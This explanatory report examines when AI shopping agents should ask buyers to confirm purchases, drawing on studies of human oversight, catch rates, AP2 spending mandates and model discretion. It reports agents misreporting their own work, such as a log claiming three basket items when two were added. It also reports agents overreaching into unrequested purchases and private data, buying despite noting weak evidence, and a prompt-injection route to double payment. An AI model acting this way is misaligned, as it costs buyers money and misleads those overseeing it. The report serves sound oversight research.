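The buyer's position may be even weaker if the agent logs in with the buyer's password. JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, warned that customers who share their login details could be responsible for an agent's unwanted actions, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

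### Retailers' terms and agent-error protection

Some retailers hold the customer responsible for what an agent buys. Target changed its terms in March 2026, Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. If a customer lets Google's Gemini agent act for them, its purchases now count as "transactions authorized by you". Target also does not guarantee that an agent will act as the customer intends, according to clauses collected by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms. The customer has to review the agent's activity and promptly report anything unauthorised.

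Best Buy likewise treats purchases made through digital agents as the customer's own, Realtid reports. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on automated navigation tools* dates Best Buy's new rules on such agents to 26 September 2026. Walmart warns customers to check what its assistant buys because the assistant can misunderstand them.

Target's terms are less harsh than they seem for goods the buyer can return. A spokesperson said the normal return and exchange policy covers agent purchases, so L for the returnable shoes is still $15. Where the law lets online buyers withdraw from a purchase, L may be lower for other goods too. The terms hurt buyers much more when a sale is final, because they make it harder to argue that the purchase was unauthorised.

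The duty to review orders also makes a confirm step more attractive. A Target customer who follows the terms reads each order after the agent places it. If reading it beforehand can replace that review, the confirm step takes almost no extra attention. The break-even loss then falls from $17.25 to $4.75, so the customer should want the agent to ask even about the returnable shoes.

American Express says it will protect eligible customers from charges related to an agent's error, according to CBS News. Kiplinger describes it as the only credit card provider that offers such protection. Stripe covers certain purchases made through its Link wallet, according to NDTV Profit.

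If a card company refunds the final-sale shoes in full after a claim that takes the buyer 10 minutes, the buyer's loss falls from $80 to $10. That is below the break-even of $17.25, so the buyer should prefer that the agent not ask for confirmation.

The buyer has even more reason to avoid confirmation if approving an order ends the protection. A mistake would then cost the buyer $10 if the agent bought without asking, but $80 if the buyer missed it and approved the order. Because the buyer misses one error in five, the average loss per wrong order would be $16 with a confirm step and $10 without one. It is unclear from American Express's promise to "eligible" customers whether its protection works this way.

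| Arrangement for the $100 shoes | Buyer's loss if the agent doesn't ask | Buyer's loss after approving a wrong order | Average saving from asking, per order | Should the buyer want a confirmation, at a cost of $0.69? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer pays but can return them | $15 | $15 | $0.60 | No, by 9 cents |
| The buyer pays and the sale is final | $80 | $80 | $3.20 | Yes |
| The card company covers every agent error | $10 | $10 | $0.40 | No |
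| The card company covers only orders the buyer didn't approve | $10 | $80 | −$0.30 | No |

When buyers are protected from an agent's mistake, someone else still has to pay for the unwanted shoes. If the card company bears that loss, it has a strong reason to require confirmation, which prevents most wrong purchases and takes 30 seconds of the buyer's time, not the company's. The buyer would rather skip the question because they no longer bear the loss.

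## What people catch when they are asked to confirm

In the shoe example, the buyer rejected 80 percent of the wrong orders the agent showed them. This catch rate (d) limits how much loss a confirmation can prevent, and in most tests people have caught a smaller share. People who approve many requests stop reading them closely. Sometimes the request leaves out the detail that is wrong, so even a careful reader would approve it. Buyers can spot other errors only by opening the merchant's page and comparing it with the agent's account.

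### A simulated day with an assistant that does too much

In August 2026, Yan tested how often people stop an agent from doing things they never asked for. The 113 participants lived in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and travel plans.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach: buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 airport lounge pass, phoning the airport, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

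Yan compared three designs:

- **Approving each action** (34 people). The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Review by a model** (44 people). A language model had judged the actions beforehand. It let 8 go ahead and sent 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreach actions.
- **The user's own rules** (35 people). Before the day began, participants chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

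Every request described the action in plain words and gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

| | Approving each action | Review by a model | The user's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds, including setting the rules |

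After statistical adjustment, the user's own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, and 14.5 points less than review by a model. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but they saved only about 13 seconds, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The rules might save more time over a longer period, since people set them only once.

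The rules protected people least because they usually left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were asked to confirm 199 of the 245 overreach actions, and they approved 133. The "never" rules blocked only 31, and another 15 ran automatically under "do it automatically". In total, 148 overreach actions ran, and participants had personally approved 90 percent of them.

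Sending decisions back to the rules group would have done no harm if its members had been as strict as the participants who approved each action. The latter denied about 60 percent of the overreach. At the same rate, the rules group would have blocked about 150 of its 245 overreach actions, or 61 percent. Instead, it denied only a third of those it saw. The experiment can't show why. Perhaps people who had just set up rules assumed that any request reaching them had already passed some kind of check.

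Yan distinguishes between having a preference and committing to it. Choosing "ask me first" only postpones the decision, although it seems like a cautious middle option. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask me first". Every attempt to open private information that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without affecting the tasks.

The two purchases followed the same pattern:

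| Share of people who approved | Approving each action | Review by a model | The user's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $12 travel insurance | 35.3% (12 of 34) | 50.0% (22 of 44) | 61.3% (19 of 31) |
| $25 lounge pass | 32.4% (11 of 34) | 38.6% (17 of 44) | 61.3% (19 of 31) |

For the two combined, people stopped 66 percent of these purchases when they approved each action, 56 percent after review by a model, and 39 percent of those that reached them under their own rules.

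These figures only approximate catch rates, because someone who approves the unrequested insurance may be glad to have it. At least 84 percent of people in every group approved the call to the airport. Participants' answers to questions before the day began provide a better clue. In the rules group, 56 of the overreach requests matched something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them, or 43 percent. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the actual case, but it seems unlikely that all of them did.

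No real money was at stake, and people may take more care with their own money. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. In the original random sample, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved each action was slightly larger, at 25 points, but the rules group had only 16 people. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a platform can't tell from its users' satisfaction whether its confirmations are protecting them.

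### What a high approval rate means

No shopping platform seems to have published how often buyers approve its agent's orders. The best figures from real use come from Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent.

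The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people check requests. If they never reject a good request, the share they reject is the error rate multiplied by the catch rate (p·d). A 97 percent approval rate could therefore come from a reviewer who catches every bad request when 3 percent are bad, or from one who catches only a tenth of them when 30 percent are bad. In the shoe example, a buyer who catches 80 percent of the errors approves 96 of every 100 orders they answer, while one who reads nothing approves all 100.

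A long run of approvals does not show that someone wants the agent to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. Twenty approvals in a row do not show whether the buyer read the orders.

To measure how often people catch errors, Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one confirmation request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

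Fatigue can explain only part of this result, since about five in six testers missed the command even early on. It may not fully explain the later decline either, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. The result comes from Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check.

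Buyers may be better at checking an order for shoes than testers were at checking commands. When Claude Code asks users to approve a plan instead of a single command, they reject 39 percent of the time. Some of those rejections are probably just requests for changes, but they show that people don't approve everything put in front of them. Users can judge a plan because they know better than anyone what they want done, and an order for shoes is more like a plan than a line of code.

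### When more requests lead to fewer catches

If each request makes the next one less likely to get a careful reading, asking about everything could let more errors through than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this effect. A program gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a person, whose reliability r depends on the number of requests so far, ℓ:

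r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C requests. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20 percent.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions of a coding agent, 83 of which he had labelled as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 who is sent all 125 actions reviews the first 25 perfectly, gets steadily worse over the next 40, and catches only one in five of the dangerous actions among the last 60. This reviewer lets through 57 percent of the dangerous actions, or about 47 of the 83.

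The safest threshold for this reviewer sends them only 64 percent of the actions, or 80, so only about 15 requests arrive after their reliability has reached its lowest point. Some of the 45 actions that nobody reviews are dangerous and still run, but the total number of dangerous actions that get through falls to about 35 of the 83, or 42 percent. That is about 12 fewer than when the reviewer is asked about every action.

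However, Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The finding that safety peaks below full review depends on how quickly the hypothetical reviewer tires, and someone who tired slowly enough would be safest reviewing everything. The decline in Anthropic's test is some evidence that fatigue is real, but those testers started at about 17 percent, while Turan's reviewer starts at 100. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so a larger share of danger would get through in practice.

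It is also unclear how closely a coding agent's 125 actions resemble someone's shopping. A buyer who approves three orders a week may never get tired of it. But if the same assistant also asks about emails, calendar entries and files, the request to buy a plane ticket might be the fortieth of the day. Asking about a box of dishwasher tablets would then take 30 seconds and also make the buyer less likely to catch a problem with the ticket.

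People can also approve too readily on the first request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on anchoring, in which people agree with a system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. A buyer who is shown a pair of shoes with an "Approve" button hasn't first decided which pair they would have picked. Having them enter their size first, as suggested earlier for expensive orders, would make them decide a small part of the purchase themselves.

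### Errors that the request doesn't show

A buyer who reads a confirmation request carefully can still miss an error if the request itself is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. When the task was to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online basket, one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant read the log and believed it, but the basket held only two.

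In another task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one, which only three participants noticed. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error, because it was in the estimated price.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others.

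Website designs can hide the error too. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 "dark patterns", page designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. On mock shopping, social media and video sites, 22 people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could pause or skip a recording, and letting it play counted as approval.

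| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options already selected for the user | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Important information hidden on the page | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Overseeing the agent helped participants with 10 of the 16 tricks, made no difference to four that everyone avoided anyway, and led to worse results on two. Participants often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms. But two-thirds of them still fell for hidden information.

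Participants also stopped looking at the rest of the page. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then returned to the site and realised that they might be too small. A purchase can be wrong even if everything in the confirmation request is true, because the buyer never sees the better product.

However, Tang and colleagues found that participants almost always examined the agent's action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, as it did before placing an order. People seem to look at a final confirmation, so it is more important that any error in the order is visible on that screen.

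### What a confirmation needs to show

Many agents' approval requests don't give people enough information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that ask "Allow this action?" with no other information. Most requests in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 31 of them, the request showed the command but not what it would do. In 80, including some of the same reports, the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests.

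For a purchase, the request should include whatever would let the buyer recognise each likely error:

| What might be wrong | What the buyer needs to see |
| --- | --- |
| The agent picked size 8 or dark blue | The exact item, with its size, colour, quantity and the merchant's picture |
| The shop is fake or unfamiliar | The seller's name and web address, and any risk the agent noted |
| There is an extra fee or a subscription | The final total, and the date and amount of any later payment |
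| The buyer can't send the shoes back | The last date for returns and who pays the postage, or "Final sale" |

These details should come from the merchant's checkout, not from the agent's summary, which can be wrong in the same way as the pizza log. Under ACP, the create call already returns most of them. But it gives the return policy as a link, which a buyer with 30 seconds to spare probably won't open. Showing "Final sale" on the screen would be more useful.

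Putting the buyer's request next to the order should also help, because "you asked for size 9" makes "size 8" easier to notice. In a second study with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar display, which listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 65 percent of wrong results with this display, compared with 52 percent with a written summary that linked to evidence and 39 percent with a flowchart of the agent's steps. However, each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference.

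A more careful test was less encouraging. It compared Magentic-UI's usual display with one that combined the list of requirements with links to the evidence, and balanced the tasks between the two. Twelve new participants together judged 48 results with each display, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose only from 73 percent with the usual display to 77 percent with the combined one. The paper's breakdown of the answers implies that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display, and that the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones.

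The new display also made people more confident in the wrong results they accepted, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7. When the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display repeated the claim with a green tick. A shopping agent that ticks "Returns accepted" after misreading the policy could likewise make its buyer less careful.

Other proposals remain untested. Tang and colleagues recommend showing which parts of a page the agent inspected and which alternatives it considered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests marking actions that are hard to undo with a colour, stating clearly what happens if nobody answers, and adding a "Modify" button beside "Approve" and "Reject". Several people in the Magentic-UI study asked for a way to do more than accept or reject. A "Modify" button would let a buyer who notices the wrong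 size correct it without cancelling the order, which might make buyers more willing to look for mistakes.

No published experiment seems to have varied the content of a purchase confirmation and counted how many wrong orders people caught. People can't catch some errors if the confirmation leaves out the relevant information, but including it doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. Yan's participants could see that the assistant was about to spend $12 on insurance they hadn't requested, and between a third and three-fifths of them approved the purchase.

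### What these catch rates mean for the shoes

The table applies several of these results to the shoe example, with the same 5 percent error rate and other costs as before. None of the tests involved buying shoes, so the figures only show how much the outcome depends on the catch rate.

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate (d) | Losses for which one confirmation is worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
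| The original assumption | 80% | $17 to $881 |
| Yan, unrequested purchases, approving each action | 66% | $21 to $521 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, either display | 54% | $25 to $384 |
| Tang and colleagues, hidden information | 33% | $41 to $264 |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 13.6% | $102 to $204 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | 5% | None |

For the final-sale shoes, where a mistake costs $80, the agent should still ask for confirmation if people catch at least 33 percent of mistakes, but it should buy without asking if they catch only 13.6 percent.

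Buyers notice some kinds of error more often than others, so a platform would need a separate catch rate for each kind. It could measure these as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing volunteers an order with a known mistake and cancelling the order if they approve it. Until a platform has done this, a catch rate of 80 percent seems optimistic for errors the buyer can't see at a glance.

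## Confirming only the purchases that need it

An agent that asks about fewer orders takes less of the buyer's time and may get a more careful answer to each question. Deciding which orders can skip confirmation is hard because the platform rarely knows each order's error rate, loss and catch rate, which it needs to apply the break-even rule. Existing designs rely on rougher signals instead, such as a spending limit, a list of approved products, missing product information, or the buyer's answers about similar orders.

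### Limits the buyer signs in advance

AP2 has a "human not present" mode for purchases made while the buyer is away. The buyer signs a set of limits, and the agent may then complete an order within those limits without asking again. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100".

Applied to the running shoes, the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples* goes like this:

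1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the buyer wants. It drafts an open Checkout Mandate, which limits what it may buy and where, and an open Payment Mandate, which limits what it may pay.
2. The trusted surface shows both to the buyer, who approves them with, for example, a fingerprint. Each mandate names a key that belongs to the agent, so a thief who copied the mandates couldn't use them.
3. The buyer leaves. When the price falls far enough, the agent fills a basket and the merchant returns a signed checkout.
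4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that exact order. They contain the hash of the merchant's checkout and are tied to the open mandates by further hashes.
5. The credential provider checks the order against the payment limits and releases a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the order against the purchase limits and has its processor take the payment.

The merchant's own software checks that the buyer signed the open mandate, that the agent named there signed the closed one, that the hash matches the latest checkout, and that the order meets every limit. The merchant therefore doesn't have to trust the agent's claim that the shoes meet the limits. If any check fails, the merchant has to refuse the order. A trusted agent company may sign instead of the buyer, as it may when the buyer is present. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) requires signed checkouts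 and mandates once the merchant and the agent platform have both chosen to use it.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate* list the limits a buyer can set. The main ones are:

| Limit | Possible setting | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products | One pair from a list of product numbers | Merchant |
| Merchants | Only these three shops | Merchant |
| Amount per payment | No more than $100 | Payment companies |
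| Date of payment | Before 30 November | Payment companies |
| Repeat purchases | Once a month, at most 12 times | Payment companies |
| Total budget for repeat purchases | No more than $1,000 | Payment companies |

The price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, so a merchant that uses an outside processor doesn't have to learn that the buyer would pay up to $100.

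The product list can be very effective at blocking the wrong item. In AP2's sample mandate, the product number identifies the shoe's size as well as its model, so if the buyer's list contains only size 9, the merchant's code will always reject size 8 without the buyer having to check. But the agent drafts the list, and if it includes size 8 by mistake and the buyer signs without noticing, the merchant's code will accept the wrong shoes.

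One signature can also cover many orders. If a buyer signs limits for 12 monthly boxes of dishwasher tablets, the 30 seconds spent reading them cost about 4 cents per box, compared with 50 cents if the agent asks before each order. If the limits stopped 80 percent of wrong boxes, they would be worthwhile whenever a wrong box cost more than about $1. When the agent asks each time, that threshold is $12.50.

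Advance limits also help when goods sell out quickly. In the concert example, if the buyer signs limits before the sale opens, the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer. With a 5 percent error rate and a loss of $120 from a wrong ticket, setting the limits is worth 50 cents of the buyer's attention if they stop more than one in twelve wrong tickets and don't block any good ones.

However, the buyer's wishes can change while a mandate is still valid. AP2 recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task, and its sample mandates last an hour. A buyer waiting for a price to drop may need a mandate that lasts weeks. For such cases, AP2 recommends that agents give buyers a way to manage their active mandates and notify them about purchases.

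An agent might also use one mandate twice. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page, for example, acts as an instruction to the agent. A manipulated agent could try to buy a $100 pair at each of two shops. AP2 tells agents not to sign a second order until they have a receipt showing that the first was rejected, and tells developers to protect those receipts from the language model. Payment companies may refuse overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If the agent signed both orders and the payment companies accepted them, a buyer who had approved $100 could pay $200.

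### What a price cap leaves open

Amazon lets a customer approve a purchase in advance by setting a target price for a product. If the price falls to that target, Amazon buys the product automatically. The customer has already chosen the product, so the main risk is that they will no longer want it by the time the price drops.

A broader request leaves many more decisions to the agent. PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent could choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip into several charges, all within the budget. If the buyer had capped only the size of each payment, the agent could exceed $3,000 in total by splitting the trip this way.

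A $100 cap on the running shoes would likewise let the agent buy the wrong size or colour, use an unknown shop, or choose a pair that can't be returned. AP2's product and merchant lists can rule out the first three mistakes. None of the limits AP2 lists covers returns, although the merchant's checkout in AP2's example includes a return policy.

Another example in AP2's documentation has a similar gap. A user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent can turn the price into a limit, but it can't do the same for "close to the main stage" unless each seating area has its own product number.

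AP2 lets companies define new limits, such as "returnable for at least 30 days". A merchant whose software doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as unmet. The merchant can then send an "unresolved constraint" error, and the agent can bring the buyer back to approve the exact order. A merchant can also require the buyer's confirmation if it isn't sure it can meet the request, for instance because the buyer hasn't named a specific product. The agent therefore asks only about orders that the limits can't settle. This seems a sensible default, but it works only if the buyer thought to set a limit on returns.

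PYMNTS reports that the Legal Context Protocol records the terms the merchant offered and the terms the agent accepted, and halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. It doesn't depend on the buyer's foresight in this way. Both triggers roughly follow the break-even rule, because expensive purchases tend to bring larger losses and agents are probably wrong more often about unfamiliar ones.

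An item's price is only a rough guide to how much money a mistaken purchase would lose. Returning a $400 coat may cost $15, while a wrong pair of $100 final-sale shoes costs $80. An agent that asks for confirmation only above $200 would ask about the coat but buy the shoes without asking.

### When people would let an agent buy

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, October 2026) examines which features of an order, besides its price, make people want to be asked before an agent places it. The study comes from ZOZO Research, part of a Japanese online fashion company. In its opening example, an agent finds a discounted pair of shoes with a wide toe for a shopper known to dislike stiff, narrow ones. The shoes suit her taste, but if the sale is final or the product page doesn't show that they would be comfortable, she may still want to be asked.

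The researchers used real customer reviews to write 270 cases, 180 about clothing and 90 about hotel rooms. Each set began with a favourable case. They then changed one factor at a time, or sometimes several, and kept the product and the request the same.

| Factor | In the favourable case | Changed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product evidence | The information resolves the shopper's main concern, such as fit | Reviews that conflict, or no information about it |
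| Reversibility | Returns within 30 days for about $8 in postage, or free cancellation for a hotel | A final sale, or a non-refundable room |
| Price | 60 percent of the shopper's limit | 12, 35 or 90 percent of the limit, or an unexplained bargain from an unrated seller |
| Urgency | In stock | Low stock, likely to sell out |
| Fit | A good match for the shopper's taste | A poor match |

Fifteen annotators imagined being the shopper in each case they judged and chose the most they would let the agent do: *don't buy*, *confirm first* or *buy automatically*. One annotator judged all 270 cases and the others judged 60 each, so each case received four or five answers.

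In the favourable cases, 37 of 63 answers were against automatic purchase, with 33 choosing "confirm first" and 4 "don't buy". One annotator was an author of the paper and another became one later, but both answered before seeing any results. Without their answers, the count was 25 of 45.

This is more cautious than the break-even rule would suggest for the returnable shoes at an error rate of 5 percent. The annotators may have expected agents to make more mistakes than that, which Visa's tests would support. They also didn't have to answer the questions they asked for. A real buyer would spend 30 seconds on each one, so the study may overstate how often people want to be asked. (The instructions did warn annotators against being too timid as well as too reckless.)

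Shimizu and colleagues compare this result with a survey of 25,590 people, in which 74 percent would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an AI complete a purchase on its own. The paper's source is a 2026 TechForge news article about a report by the consultancy Accenture. It doesn't give the wording of the question, which could matter a great deal, since 31 percent in Okta's survey said they were likely to allow an unreviewed purchase.

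In the favourable cases, 41 percent of answers allowed automatic purchase, about four times the survey's share, although the researchers consider the two results consistent. The panel was small and the tasks were different, but a plausible reason for the gap is that people are more willing to approve a particular order with good terms than autonomous buying in general. If so, when a platform offers only a single switch for automatic buying, most people will leave it off, including some who would accept it for many of their orders.

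The annotators often disagreed, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about final sales, where two people judging the same case gave the same answer 71 percent of the time, usually "confirm first". That figure fell to 39 percent when only the price changed and 34 percent when the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste. A platform could ask every buyer to confirm final sales by default, but it would need to know more about each buyer to decide whether an expensive or unusual item needs confirmation.

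Some of the disagreement may come from individual annotators being inconsistent. Nobody judged the same case twice, so the study can't show whether people would give the same answer a week later. The annotators also came from the researchers' own professional and academic network and were spending an imaginary shopper's money.

### How models use their discretion

The researchers gave similar cases to 16 language models from four vendors, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4. The models acted as shopping agents under five standing instructions. The most cautious instruction was to buy only if confident and to ask if there was any doubt. The most permissive was to buy the best match and not bother checking.

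The table shows how often the models held back, either by asking or by not buying.

| Case | Most cautious instruction | Most permissive instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything favourable, clothing | 66% | 3% |
| Missing or conflicting evidence, clothing | 100% | 60% |
| Missing or conflicting evidence, hotels | 98% | 59% |
| Final sale, clothing | 92% | 17% |
| Non-refundable room, hotels | 81% | 10% |

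The cautious instruction prevented most of the risky purchases, but it also delayed two-thirds of the favourable ones. The permissive instruction let nearly all the favourable purchases through, but it made the models much less cautious about final sales, the purchases that annotators most agreed the agent should ask about. The wording of an instruction therefore strongly affects how much an agent buys, but it is a poor way to control which purchases the agent asks about.

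When the evidence was weak, models differed widely in how often they held back. Under the permissive instruction, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models still held back nearly every time, while some of the smaller models almost never did. The more careful models also refused more orders that the annotators would have allowed.

Price had almost no effect until it passed the shopper's stated limit. Under the three more permissive instructions, the models bought 91 to 99 percent of the time whether the price was 12 percent of the limit or 90 percent. At 120 percent of the limit, they bought in only 0.4 percent of cases. Even models that bought every time below the limit stopped completely above it. A clear spending limit therefore seems to work well even as an instruction, but it doesn't make models more cautious about prices just below it. Someone who sets a $100 limit to give the agent some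 room may get a $98 item as readily as a $40 one.

Some models became less careful when warned that an item might sell out. Under the permissive instruction, the warning raised purchases on weak evidence by an average of 12 percentage points, and by up to 40 points for a single model. The annotators became more cautious in the same situation. Models also bought 89 percent of items that were a poor match for the shopper's taste, although the annotators were divided on these, with 29 percent of their answers allowing an automatic purchase.

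In 60 percent of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting. ScamWorld also found cases where agents noted a specific risk and paid anyway.

When told that the user had delegated the purchase and didn't want unnecessary interruptions, the models chose the middle option, asking for confirmation, in only 4 percent of cases, while annotators chose "confirm first" in half of their answers. Depending on the model, they bought in 39 to 87 percent of the cases where the annotator had not authorised automatic purchase.

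These percentages depend on how the researchers built the cases and don't measure how often agents overreach in real shops. Each case was a short card with separate labels for the return policy, price limit and stock, but an agent on a real website would first have to find that information. When the researchers tested five of the models on the evidence cases in long, web-style product pages, the gap between purchase rates on good and weak evidence shrank only slightly, from 65 to 57 percentage points.

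### A second model that decides when to ask

Shimizu and colleagues also tested a way to catch purchases made on weak evidence. When the agent is about to buy, a separate, cheaper model reads only the shopper's main concern and the product information, and checks whether the information resolves the concern. If it doesn't, the shopper gets a confirmation request; otherwise the order goes through.

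Suppose the running-shoe buyer's past reviews complain about narrow shoes. The agent buys the shoes if the product page describes a wide toe and reviewers confirm it, but asks the buyer first if the page doesn't mention the width. The second model isn't given the standing instruction "don't bother checking with me", so the instruction can't influence its answer.

The researchers applied this check to decisions the 16 models had already made about clothing. It removed every purchase made on weak evidence, under all five instructions.

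| Standing instruction, in brief | Confirmations if the agent always asks | Confirmations with the checking model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy only if confident, and ask if in any doubt | 92 | 0 |
| Buy if it clearly fits, and ask if unsure | 197 | 2 |
| Complete the purchase | 503 | 111 |
| Buy the best match without checking back, if it looks suitable | 622 | 176 |
| Just buy the best match, and don't bother checking | 657 | 181 |

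Under the most permissive instruction, the check produced 28 percent as many questions as confirming every purchase would have, and it interrupted only 2 percent of purchases that had good evidence. Relying on the agent's own assessment of the evidence would have caught 60 percent of the weak purchases, so the second model's separate judgement made a real difference.

The same approach could make asking worthwhile for the returnable shoes. Suppose a check flags 28 of 100 orders, and these include 4 of the 5 wrong ones. With the usual catch rate and costs, the results compared with never asking are:

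| Policy | Wrong orders stopped, per 100 | Net saving if a mistake costs $15 | Net saving if a mistake costs $80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about every order | 4 | −$9 | $251 |
| Ask about flagged orders only | 3.2 | $29 | $237 |

For the returnable pair, asking only about flagged orders turns a small loss into a gain. For the final-sale pair, asking about every order is still slightly better because missing a wrong order is expensive. But if answering fewer questions raised the buyer's catch rate from 80 to 85 percent, asking only about flagged orders would be better there too.

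A real check would probably do worse than the one in the study. The researchers created the weak cases by removing or contradicting product evidence, then tested a model built to detect missing or contradictory evidence. Its verdict matched their labels 96 percent of the time, and they acknowledge that this is partly a result of the design. The number of confirmations, 181, also depends on how many weak cases they included, and a real shop might have many more or far fewer.

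The check also covers only evidence. It would let through a well-documented pair of shoes on final sale, even though most of the annotators wanted to be asked about final sales. It also wouldn't catch a wrong size unless size was the shopper's main concern. A platform could cover final sales with a simple rule in ordinary code, as long as the merchant's checkout lists the return terms in a form the code can read.

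### Learning one buyer's limits

Because people disagreed about price and taste, Shimizu and colleagues tried to learn each annotator's own boundary for automatic purchases. They described each case by its evidence, reversibility, price, urgency and fit, then used logistic regression to weight each factor from one person's answers. If someone often allows automatic purchases but almost never allows them for final-sale items, a final sale gets a large negative weight. The model combines the weights that apply to a new order to estimate the probability that this person would let the agent buy it automatically.

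Given 30 to 40 of a person's answers, the method predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in other cases. Its accuracy was 79 percent for the median annotator and ranged from 61 to 93 percent across individuals. Models trained on other people's answers were much less accurate, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people.

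However, 79 percent is less impressive than it seems, because most answers were against letting the agent buy automatically. In a related comparison, the learned boundary was right 82 percent of the time, while always guessing the person's more common answer was right 68 percent of the time. Of the 80 combinations of model and standing instruction tested, the best was right 72 percent of the time, and choosing a combination for each person did no better.

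More important for a buyer, the annotator had allowed an automatic purchase in only about 63 percent of the cases where the agent, using the learned boundary, would have made one. In the rest, the agent would have skipped a question that the person wanted. That error rate may be acceptable for returnable T-shirts, but it is too high for final sales unless the platform adds a fixed rule for them.

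The boundary also didn't carry over between clothing and hotels. A model trained on one person's answers in one category and tested on the other chose correctly among the three options only 31 to 32 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing. Within a single category, it was right 83 to 91 percent of the time. This test is weak evidence about people in general because it used only the annotator who had judged all 270 cases, who was also one of the authors. But the annotators as a group also treated the categories differently, allowing automatic purchase in 50 percent of hotel answers and 25 percent of clothing answers.

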